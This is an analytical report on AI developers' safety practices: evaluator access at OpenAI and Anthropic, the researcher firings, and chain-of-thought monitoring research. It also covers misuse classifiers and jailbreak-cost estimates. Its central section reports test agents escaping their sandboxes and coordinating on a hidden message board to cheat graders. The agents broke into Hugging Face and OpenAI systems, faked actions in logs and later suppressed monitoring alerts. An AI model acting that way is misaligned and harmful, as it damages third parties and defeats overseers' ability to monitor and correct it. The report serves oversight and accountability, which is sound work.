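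They dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a published letter, the three added that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

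OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. The company denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement.

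Outsiders cannot yet tell from the public record whether the researchers leaked information or the allegation was a pretext. OpenAI has not disclosed what it believes they shared, though it may have good legal reasons for not discussing former employees. The researchers have an obvious interest in having their own account believed.

The dismissals matter for embedded evaluation whatever their cause, because evaluators learn much of what they know by talking to staff. Staff who have just seen colleagues lose their jobs after contact with METR will probably be more careful about what they tell it. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to pull back from METR altogether. OpenAI did not do so, and it included METR among the evaluators it announced the following month.

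### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a lab that researches how to test AI systems, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had promised independent assessments. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length and observes that the announcement did not mention Altman's own pledge.

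| Assessor | What it will examine | Time | Limits on access or publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | OpenAI chooses the staff; it may redact confidential material |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of monitoring is not yet settled | Not announced | One training run, within "agreed access" |
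| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer study intended for early 2027 | Pre-approved models, documents and researchers; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Not announced | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

METR's study covers one run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and sample checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour, and monitoring results. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader.

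Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They also cannot publish what they learn from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. For example, if logs confirmed an engineer's claim that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo could publish it. If Apollo had no logs and OpenAI declined to confirm the claim, Apollo could only report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

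OpenAI cannot redact a finding from Apollo's reports simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are better than those of the summer exercise, in which METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions independently.

### What the critics said

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the four assessors had very narrow scopes, only two seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). Korbak called Altman's original promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why this was necessary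 given Altman's promise.

thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but makes what is probably the most serious complaint, that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He also describes Goodfire's role as close to contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned this down, which suggests some independence. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the terms it cites come from the announcements themselves.

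OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations had no agreed standards yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

### A first step or a retreat

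OpenAI had several proposals to work from, although there are no agreed standards. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by 48 authors led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, sets out four levels of assurance, from short audits of a system to continuous checks that would work even if a company tried to deceive the auditor. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises them. Charnock and colleagues published more practical recommendations in September. The table compares the two companies with the main recommendations.

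| GovAI researchers' recommendation | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's four agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Access equal to that of internal staff who do similar work | Roughly, with three exclusions | No; selected models, records and people |
| Continuous presence | Yes, as promised | No; four months at most among the announced periods |
| Alignment, monitoring and the permissions of internal agents all in scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Alignment and parts of monitoring |
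| Evaluator controls the findings; developer may redact only sensitive material | Yes | Largely for Apollo; not for Transluce on internal-only models |

OpenAI does much better by Apollo's standard. Apollo had asked for outsiders to examine training as it happens, and it will get checkpoints, training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in the training. Apollo had suggested that early trials of such access could start with developers running outside tests themselves, so OpenAI has gone past that first step.

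There is also a good case that narrow terms are normal at the beginning. The summer exercise at OpenAI took two people three weeks, or about 1.5 person-months. Apollo's team alone will put in 24 person-months. Charnock and colleagues accept shorter, periodic reviews in the interim where continuous ones are not yet feasible, partly because few organisations can do this work.

Developers also have real reasons for caution. An evaluator working on site may overhear secrets that would help a rival. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Courts can also force evaluators to hand over what they have collected. This was a realistic concern for OpenAI, which California sued over its handling of safety in the same week as the agreements, although OpenAI has not given it as a reason.

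These arguments explain why a company might start with limited access, but not why Altman promised employee-like access. Anthropic faced similar risks to its secrets and gave METR roughly employee-like access within five weeks, so technical difficulty cannot be the main obstacle. Anthropic had a head start because METR had already tested its monitoring in March and reviewed several of its risk reports, but OpenAI had also hosted METR twice over the summer.

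The gap therefore supports the charge, but cost explains less of it than one might expect. Letting outsiders read Slack or choose which employees to interview would take little money, computing power or time. Yet OpenAI conceded access to training data and checkpoints, which is technically harder to provide, more readily than access to conversations. The access it held back would mostly let outsiders come across problems that nobody had asked them to look for. Developers seem to resist some invisible measures because adopting them would expose other failures.

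Companies do not always insist on that control. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a long METR questionnaire for an industry-wide risk study in 2026, supplied non-public information and let METR publish without the companies' approval. MINT Research notes that Google DeepMind researchers have also described a way of testing in which the company "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", so a developer could not prepare its model for the questions. But Google, Meta and xAI are not known to have accepted embedded evaluators by late November, though xAI's Elon Musk supports the idea.

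OpenAI's next agreements will be a fairer test of its willingness to give outside evaluators access than its first. It says it intends to let Transluce see how test results inform release decisions in early 2027, and the scope of METR's broader study of OpenAI's monitoring has not yet been agreed. If both go ahead on wider terms, that will support OpenAI's description of the November agreements as a pilot.

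## Safeguards and resources inside the company

External evaluators working inside Anthropic or OpenAI can now see some of the developer's private safety practices. For most of the period since 2023, only staff knew how much computing power safety research received and whether anyone was monitoring the models that the company trained and tested.

### The 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It made an unusually specific promise to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years.

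Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to the 20%. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told the magazine that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. They also said the company had never made clear how it would spread the 20% over the four years. Leike resigned that month and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. OpenAI dissolved the team within days.

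Altman answered that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. When US senators asked about the pledge that summer, OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to safety over several years, and that this had always covered safety work across the whole company. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI did say that many teams would contribute, which gives this reading some support. But it tied the 20% to controlling superintelligent systems and described the safety of existing products as separate work. Under the later wording, OpenAI could count ChatGPT's content filters, which it needs anyway to sell the product.

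The promise would also have become easier to keep each year as OpenAI's computing power grew. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023. It then owed 20 units over four years, or five a year. If it had 500 units to use in a later year, five would be only 1% of them. The pledge was hardest to keep at the start, when chips were scarce and product teams wanted them too, and the refusals reportedly happened then. Technical difficulty cannot explain the shortfall, because handing over chips requires no scientific advance. The main weakness of this evidence is that most of the witnesses were anonymous, but Leike spoke publicly, and OpenAI has published no figures that contradict them.

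As far as the public record shows, no leading developer now reports what share of its computing power or staff works on safety. Some report growth without giving a total. Google DeepMind's safety researchers wrote in August 2024 that their team had grown by 39% the previous year and by 37% so far that year. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was "investing significantly more" in its ability to intervene when models misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Without a starting figure, outsiders cannot judge how large that investment is.

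### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking, so it could measure the models' full ability.

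OpenAI described the set-up in a technical report that August. The agents worked in sandboxes, computing environments cut off from other systems, and had no direct internet connection. But they could fetch software from a shared internal store, and they got out through it. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on sale, also took part.

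*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) of METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had used the store as a message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks impossible to solve honestly. They had quickly worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but wrongly expected the scoring software to check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it.

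The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. Agents also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI's chronology shows how much the company had seen beforehand.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
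|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving each other notes in the software store during training | No recorded response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | Around this time, an internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Set off a security alert by probing the research network | On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
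| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Found that agents had taken administrator control, shut the store down and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Got back onto the internet and set up a new message board | Had resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Received an alert, stopped the test and traced the link to Hugging Face |

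Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI, unaware that its own agents were responsible, wrote to Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. The alert that finally exposed the agents concerned OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might well have learned of their role from Hugging Face, because Hugging Face's investigation had already found the address of OpenAI's software store.

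### What the safeguards would have cost

OpenAI has not published the cost of its fixes, so we have to estimate it from the kind of work involved and how quickly the company did it.

| Safeguard | State before the attack | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate logins for the software store | Missing; many agents shared one login | Low; OpenAI withdrew the shared login from new work within two days |
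| Passing warnings to the right people | Weak; leaders of incident response did not grasp what the message board meant | Low |
| Stopping a suspicious test | Available on 27 June but not used | Low; the test might have to run again |
| Automatic monitoring of the agents' written reasoning | In use for internal coding, but not focused on research | Moderate; mainly computing power |
| Closing every indirect route to the internet | Weak; shared services offered a way round the sandbox | High; new infrastructure and slower research |

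Most of these safeguards were cheap, and outsiders could not see any of them. This fits the claim that developers neglect invisible measures even when they cost little.

Monitoring is the most important case. OpenAI says the system it now uses to check models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That probably overstates the monitor's ability, because OpenAI had by then improved its searches for this kind of behaviour. But the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing, so even a cruder monitor would have had a good chance of catching them.

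Reading so much text costs money. Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI gave them, on an investigation that centred on the records of about 1,300 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in these tests. Routine monitoring can be much shallower, and a company can save the expensive analysis for cases that look suspicious, but monitoring would still cost more than a new login.

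OpenAI could also have made the test less dangerous. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and the test's creators had suspected that some were impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI could easily have removed them, but it would have lost any that were very hard but solvable, which are the best measure of a stronger model. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to join the board, so a tighter limit on reasoning time would have reduced the risk and saved money, but it would also have made the measurement less complete.

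OpenAI also left out instructions that it gives its models in customer products. In later experiments, which it calls preliminary, it found that the standard product set-up, including an instruction to stay within bounds, could make agents over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside the task. OpenAI had a good reason to remove the hacking filters, since they would have blocked the test. It had less reason to leave out the instructions, which might lower the score a little, because a hacking test does not require an agent to attack another company.

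Some of the trouble began in training. After the attack, OpenAI went back through the models' stored reasoning and found that models had been rewarded after cheating, for instance by copying an answer from a place they should not have been able to reach. Cheating became more common over at least one training run behind the main model. OpenAI had this evidence before the attack but had not searched it for cheating.

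### What the investigations left out

OpenAI set the dates that the outside investigators could examine, and nearly all the agent records they reviewed were from 7 July or later. Their review did not cover the company's response or its planned fixes. The account of what staff knew in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI alone, though it is still fairly credible because it embarrasses the company.

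Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that a harsh report might have discouraged companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this concern affected some of their decisions in drafting and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions and say they noted anything important that OpenAI removed.

The two reports give different impressions of how well the agents concealed their actions. The outside investigators found that about 7% of the records they evaluated contained some successfully faked actions, all on a small scale. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both could be true if the agents could fake actions in a record without altering the underlying log, but readers cannot check this. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging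 Face* that OpenAI also did not publish the instructions it had given the agents.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that it wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. Such access would show whether the behaviour was common long before July, which a one-week investigation cannot show.

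### Incidents at other developers

The industry already knew about the general danger. METR's industry-wide study covering the risks of AI models inside companies had come out in May 2026, two months before the attack.

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta each said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic disclosed its breaches on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), they happened in badly configured tests dating back to April. The timing suggests that Anthropic searched its old records, or decided to publish what it had found there, only after a rival's failure made the subject urgent.

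Reuters reports that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. On 16 September, OpenAI published a new policy of leaning towards disclosure even when unsure how much an incident mattered.

OpenAI says every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. Axios's reporting and NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) name Anthropic and Meta but give no comparable case at Google. Google may have better containment, or it may have searched less thoroughly.

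### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but that it was breaking its internal policies and continuing tests despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. No court has ruled on these allegations.

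The suit rests on two parts of California law, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI broke it by misleading people about safety and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, which means harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible damage from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's value to society.

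California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court treated 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could count violations differently and reach a much higher figure, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably cost the company more.

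The state's complaint says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, but the others were not necessarily attacks. OpenAI counted the cases itself, and the public does not know what it counted as a loss of control, which could include an agent briefly reaching a forbidden website. The count may also be high partly because OpenAI searched millions of records after July.

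NPR notes that the figure is still higher than what OpenAI had disclosed publicly. If it is accurate, the company knew of many incidents that outsiders did not know about, even after promising to lean towards disclosure. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and heavily summarised or redacted documents.

In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over an industry-wide problem. He said the company's steps since July included publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a way to identify agents that depart from their instructions. He also said OpenAI had cooperated constructively with the attorney general and would continue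 to.

A court could check some of the disputed facts. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI says that its own alert on 19 July started the investigation and that it then contacted Hugging Face. The state also relies on later disclosures by OpenAI, which reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. This suggests that OpenAI, which added monitors after the attack, must also protect them from the models they watch.

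In 2023, lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine warned that a regulator could treat a broken safety promise as deception. California is now testing that idea on measures the public cannot see. If it wins, companies will have a stronger reason either to implement the internal safeguards they describe or to say less about them.

### Keeping a model's reasoning out of its reward

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer or act. During reinforcement learning, grading software scores the result to set the reward, and a developer can give the grader the reasoning as well, or only the answer and the actions. This internal choice separates cost from visibility better than the attack does, because it costs almost nothing.

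Safety researchers want developers to hide a model's reasoning from the grader during training. If a developer penalises a model for writing out a plan to cheat on a programming task, the model may learn to stop cheating, or it may learn to cheat without writing the plan down. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When they penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it eventually learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. A monitor that read the reasoning then missed much of the misbehaviour.

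The practice mostly requires the developer to control which text reaches the grader, though it also rules out a quick way to make the reasoning look better. OpenAI said in 2024 that it did not want to train its models' raw reasoning to comply with its policies, or to show users reasoning that had not been trained this way. It showed them summaries instead, which makes the product slightly worse. Outsiders cannot see the graders.

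OpenAI adopted this practice early and published the experiment that best supports it, which suggests that developers do not neglect everything invisible. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) then urged developers to take care that training did not make reasoning harder to monitor. Its signatories included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Korbak and Balesni later joined OpenAI and were among the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026.

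Companies have been less careful about checking that they follow the practice. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let its reward software see the reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which were already on sale. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this on purpose, and it gained little from the error. But an automatic check on what the reward software receives would have been cheap to build, and the error lasted through the training of several models. Outsiders know about the error because Anthropic investigated and published its findings.

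Developers also benefit from keeping a model's reasoning honest, because engineers read it to find out why the model fails. A company therefore has a reason to do this even if no outsider asks, so the practice is a weaker test of whether developers adopt measures because those measures are visible.

OpenAI's plans after the attack will make the practice harder to maintain. The company intends to monitor reasoning throughout reinforcement learning and to use more reward models that discourage bad behaviour. It did not say in its plan whether those reward models would be given the reasoning. If they are, later models may learn to leave out open admissions like those that let investigators reconstruct the attack in July.

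### Neglect or surprise

OpenAI has a reasonable case that parts of the attack were new. It calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorisation, and the agents used flaws in the software store that its maker did not know about. Companies could not have bought a finished solution. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) quotes researchers as saying that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

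But OpenAI already had evidence that agents could get out of its sandbox, even if it did not foresee a coordinated attack by hundreds of them. Staff had seen agents reach the internet in May. By 5 July, the company knew that agents had taken control of an important internal system, and it restarted the hacking tests two days later. It had fixed the weaknesses it knew about. That would have been a sensible response to an ordinary software fault, but these agents had been looking for new ways out for weeks.

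The speed of the later response supports the same conclusion. On 20 July, once OpenAI realised what its agents had done, it initially cut off all outbound network access for this kind of research work and required stronger sandboxes. It could therefore contain the agents within a day if it accepted the disruption. It could have made the same temporary stop in June or early July, although permanent containment that still lets researchers work is much harder. NPR reports that OpenAI also admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important, so some people inside the company had seen the need for such monitoring.

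It is less clear that OpenAI neglected these safeguards because outsiders could not see them. It was already monitoring the reasoning of its internal coding agents, and outsiders could not see that monitoring either. More likely, the company watched the agents that could damage its own code and assumed that the sandbox made the others harmless. It may also have wanted to avoid slowing its research by monitoring all of it and stopping tests for every alert.

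No public document shows anyone at OpenAI rejecting a safeguard because it was too expensive or because nobody would notice its absence. If the two sides in California's case have to exchange evidence, internal messages from May and June could show what staff asked for and why they did not get it.

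## Costly safeguards on released products

OpenAI switched off its hacking filters for the test that ended in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic both leave such filters on in the products they sell, although the filters use computing power and sometimes block paying customers. The charge that developers delay costly, invisible measures has much less support in the record on these safeguards than in the record on internal ones.

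### How a misuse classifier works

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past this training. A misuse classifier is a separate model that screens the conversation and can block an answer even after a jailbreak has worked on the main model.

The best documented design comes from Anthropic and is described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The team began with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English about what the system should allow and forbid. For example, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model used the rules to write large numbers of harmless and harmful conversations, and the team trained two classifiers on them. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the main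 model writes it and updates its estimate of harm after every word or part of a word. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Lowering the threshold stops more attackers but also interrupts more honest users.

Anthropic designed the system to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the dangerous questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, so a single answer is of little use. The most successful attacker in the tests got detailed answers to six questions out of ten. An attacker with a 60% chance on each question would have about a 0.6% chance of getting detailed answers to all ten. Real attackers can try again after a failure, so their odds would be higher, but a universal jailbreak would remove the obstacle.

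### What the classifiers cost

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems, only one of which was practical to use in a product. The first was a prototype that 183 active participants attacked over two months, for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological and similar weapons. No participant got the prototype to answer all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

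The second system used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, the classifiers raised the share of jailbreak attempts that Claude blocked from 14% to more than 95%. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 customer conversations, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance.

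People soon attacked a version of the system in a week-long public challenge in February 2025. Anthropic's announcement of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people got past at least the first of eight questions, spending about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people had by the end, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

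A year later, Anthropic had greatly reduced the computing the classifiers needed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that screens every conversation with a probe, a very small classifier that uses calculations the main model has already made. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which checks the request and the answer together. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.

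The table applies both overheads to a company that spends $1 billion a year on running its models.

| | Prototype | January 2025 version | January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added computing cost | Not published | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Added cost on $1 billion a year | – | $237 million | $10 million |
| Refusals | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 0.05% of traffic |
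| Attacks by people | Over 3,000 hours | None in the paper | Over 1,700 hours |

These sums assume that every model has the classifiers. If only the company's strongest model had them, and that model accounted for 40% of the spending, the older version of the classifiers would add about $95 million.

The 1% figure is plausible. Cunningham and colleagues report only relative compute, with the new system using 3.5% as much as the previous generation. If the previous generation added 23.7% to the main model's compute, the new one would add about 0.8%. However, the two papers did not measure exactly the same older system, and the same classifier would add a larger percentage to a smaller main model.

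The redesign explains less of the fall in refusals than the table suggests, because the previous generation had already cut them to 0.073% of traffic before Cunningham and colleagues changed the architecture. Their attackers found no universal jailbreak for the final system. But the researchers disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme had found some for an intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort. The result for the final version may therefore depend on who tried to break it.

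Average refusal rates also don't show which users are wrongly refused most often. In one experiment in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the classifiers wrongly blocked 17.9% of a set of advanced biology questions, and 21.5% after Anthropic retrained them to stop new jailbreaks. A working biologist may find the classifiers a serious nuisance even though most customers will never notice them.

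### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 Deployment Standard

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these classifiers in May 2025. The company's policy required stronger protection for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a model had to meet both the ASL-3 Security Standard, which covers the weights, and the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which requires the product to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its dangerous abilities.

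As with the security controls, Anthropic applied this protection before it had established that the model needed it. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under its older standard, according to its system card for the two models.

The classifiers were only part of the expense. Anthropic also runs slower, more powerful classifiers over past conversations to find jailbreaks that got through. It pays up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, hires firms to watch forums and black markets, and vets organisations that need exemptions for legitimate work. In a test of how fast it could respond to new jailbreaks, Anthropic trained a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluated it in one to two hours. The new classifier cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%.

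Anthropic did limit the burden of these safeguards. The classifiers it deployed were smaller than the ones people had spent thousands of hours attacking, and at first they covered only biological weapons. It called the extra computation "moderate" and gave no figure. It also read its own standard as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm, and rejected stricter readings that would bring "disproportionate costs". Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That could still mean more than a month a year, although the company thought such jailbreaks would usually make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues later found some support for this when two jailbreaks cut Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%.

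Anthropic had reserved the right to remove the protections if they proved unnecessary for the model. A later Anthropic risk report still lists classifiers, monitoring and bounties among the safeguards for ASL-3 models, so the company has continued the practice.

### ChatGPT agent and the models after it

OpenAI took a similar step when it released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. The company wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still treated the model as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which its framework requires extra safeguards.

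A fast classifier checks all of the product's traffic for biology-related content and passes what it finds to a reasoning model, which determines whether the user can see the answer. On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous content, and 35% of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI said it had accepted more false alarms to catch more dangerous answers. It also bans users who seek help with biological weapons and, in extreme cases, may report them to the police.

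AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* called the safeguards moderately robust but doubted that they would stop sophisticated users from repeatedly jailbreaking the system, or that banning people would work. OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses that testers found before the launch, so nobody knew how hard it would be to find another.

The safeguards have since spread to more models. OpenAI also treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High", according to the model's system card. In 2026 it gave all three GPT-5.6 models the same rating in biology, reports NeuralTrust, a vendor of AI security products. These include the first smaller, faster models to reach "High" in any category. Screening is relatively more expensive on small models, so extending the safeguards to them cost OpenAI proportionally more than before.

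### Similar models with weaker protection

By August 2025, four companies had said their strongest models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. AI Lab Watch compared what each had done about it.

| Model | Safeguard against misuse | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Classifiers from launch | Published test results |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Two-stage screening from launch | Published test results |
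| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | Classifiers | Almost none published |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | "Filters", announced about six weeks after launch | Company's own refusal rates, which AI Lab Watch found dubious |

xAI claimed that Grok 4 refused almost all harmful requests even without its filters. AI Lab Watch found this hard to believe because the model answered direct questions about making sarin, a nerve gas. It allowed that xAI might have chosen a narrow safeguard that worked well within its limits. Google DeepMind's classifiers may have been better than its brief report suggested.

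Developers that publish their model weights cannot rely on classifiers at all, because anyone who runs the model can remove them.

### Independent tests

Outsiders can test these safeguards, so the evidence doesn't have to come from the developers. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025. Over four rounds of testing and repair, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI says it fixed all seven.

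The work continued through the release of GPT-5 in August, by which time the institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Its testers had two advantages over criminals. They could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and OpenAI had turned off its system for banning users. According to OpenAI, the institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, an attacker would have needed sophisticated techniques and would have set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned the account first. The institute's view comes from OpenAI's own account, though OpenAI also disclosed many failures in it.

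FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent and found three weaknesses that let it get past some, but not all, of the defences. It judged the product more resistant to biological misuse than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

A year later, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared four companies' models under identical conditions. FAR.AI built a tool that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts about hacking and about chemical, biological and other weapons. It then estimated how much an attacker with this tool would have to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

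| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 for all fields; $24 for hacking alone |

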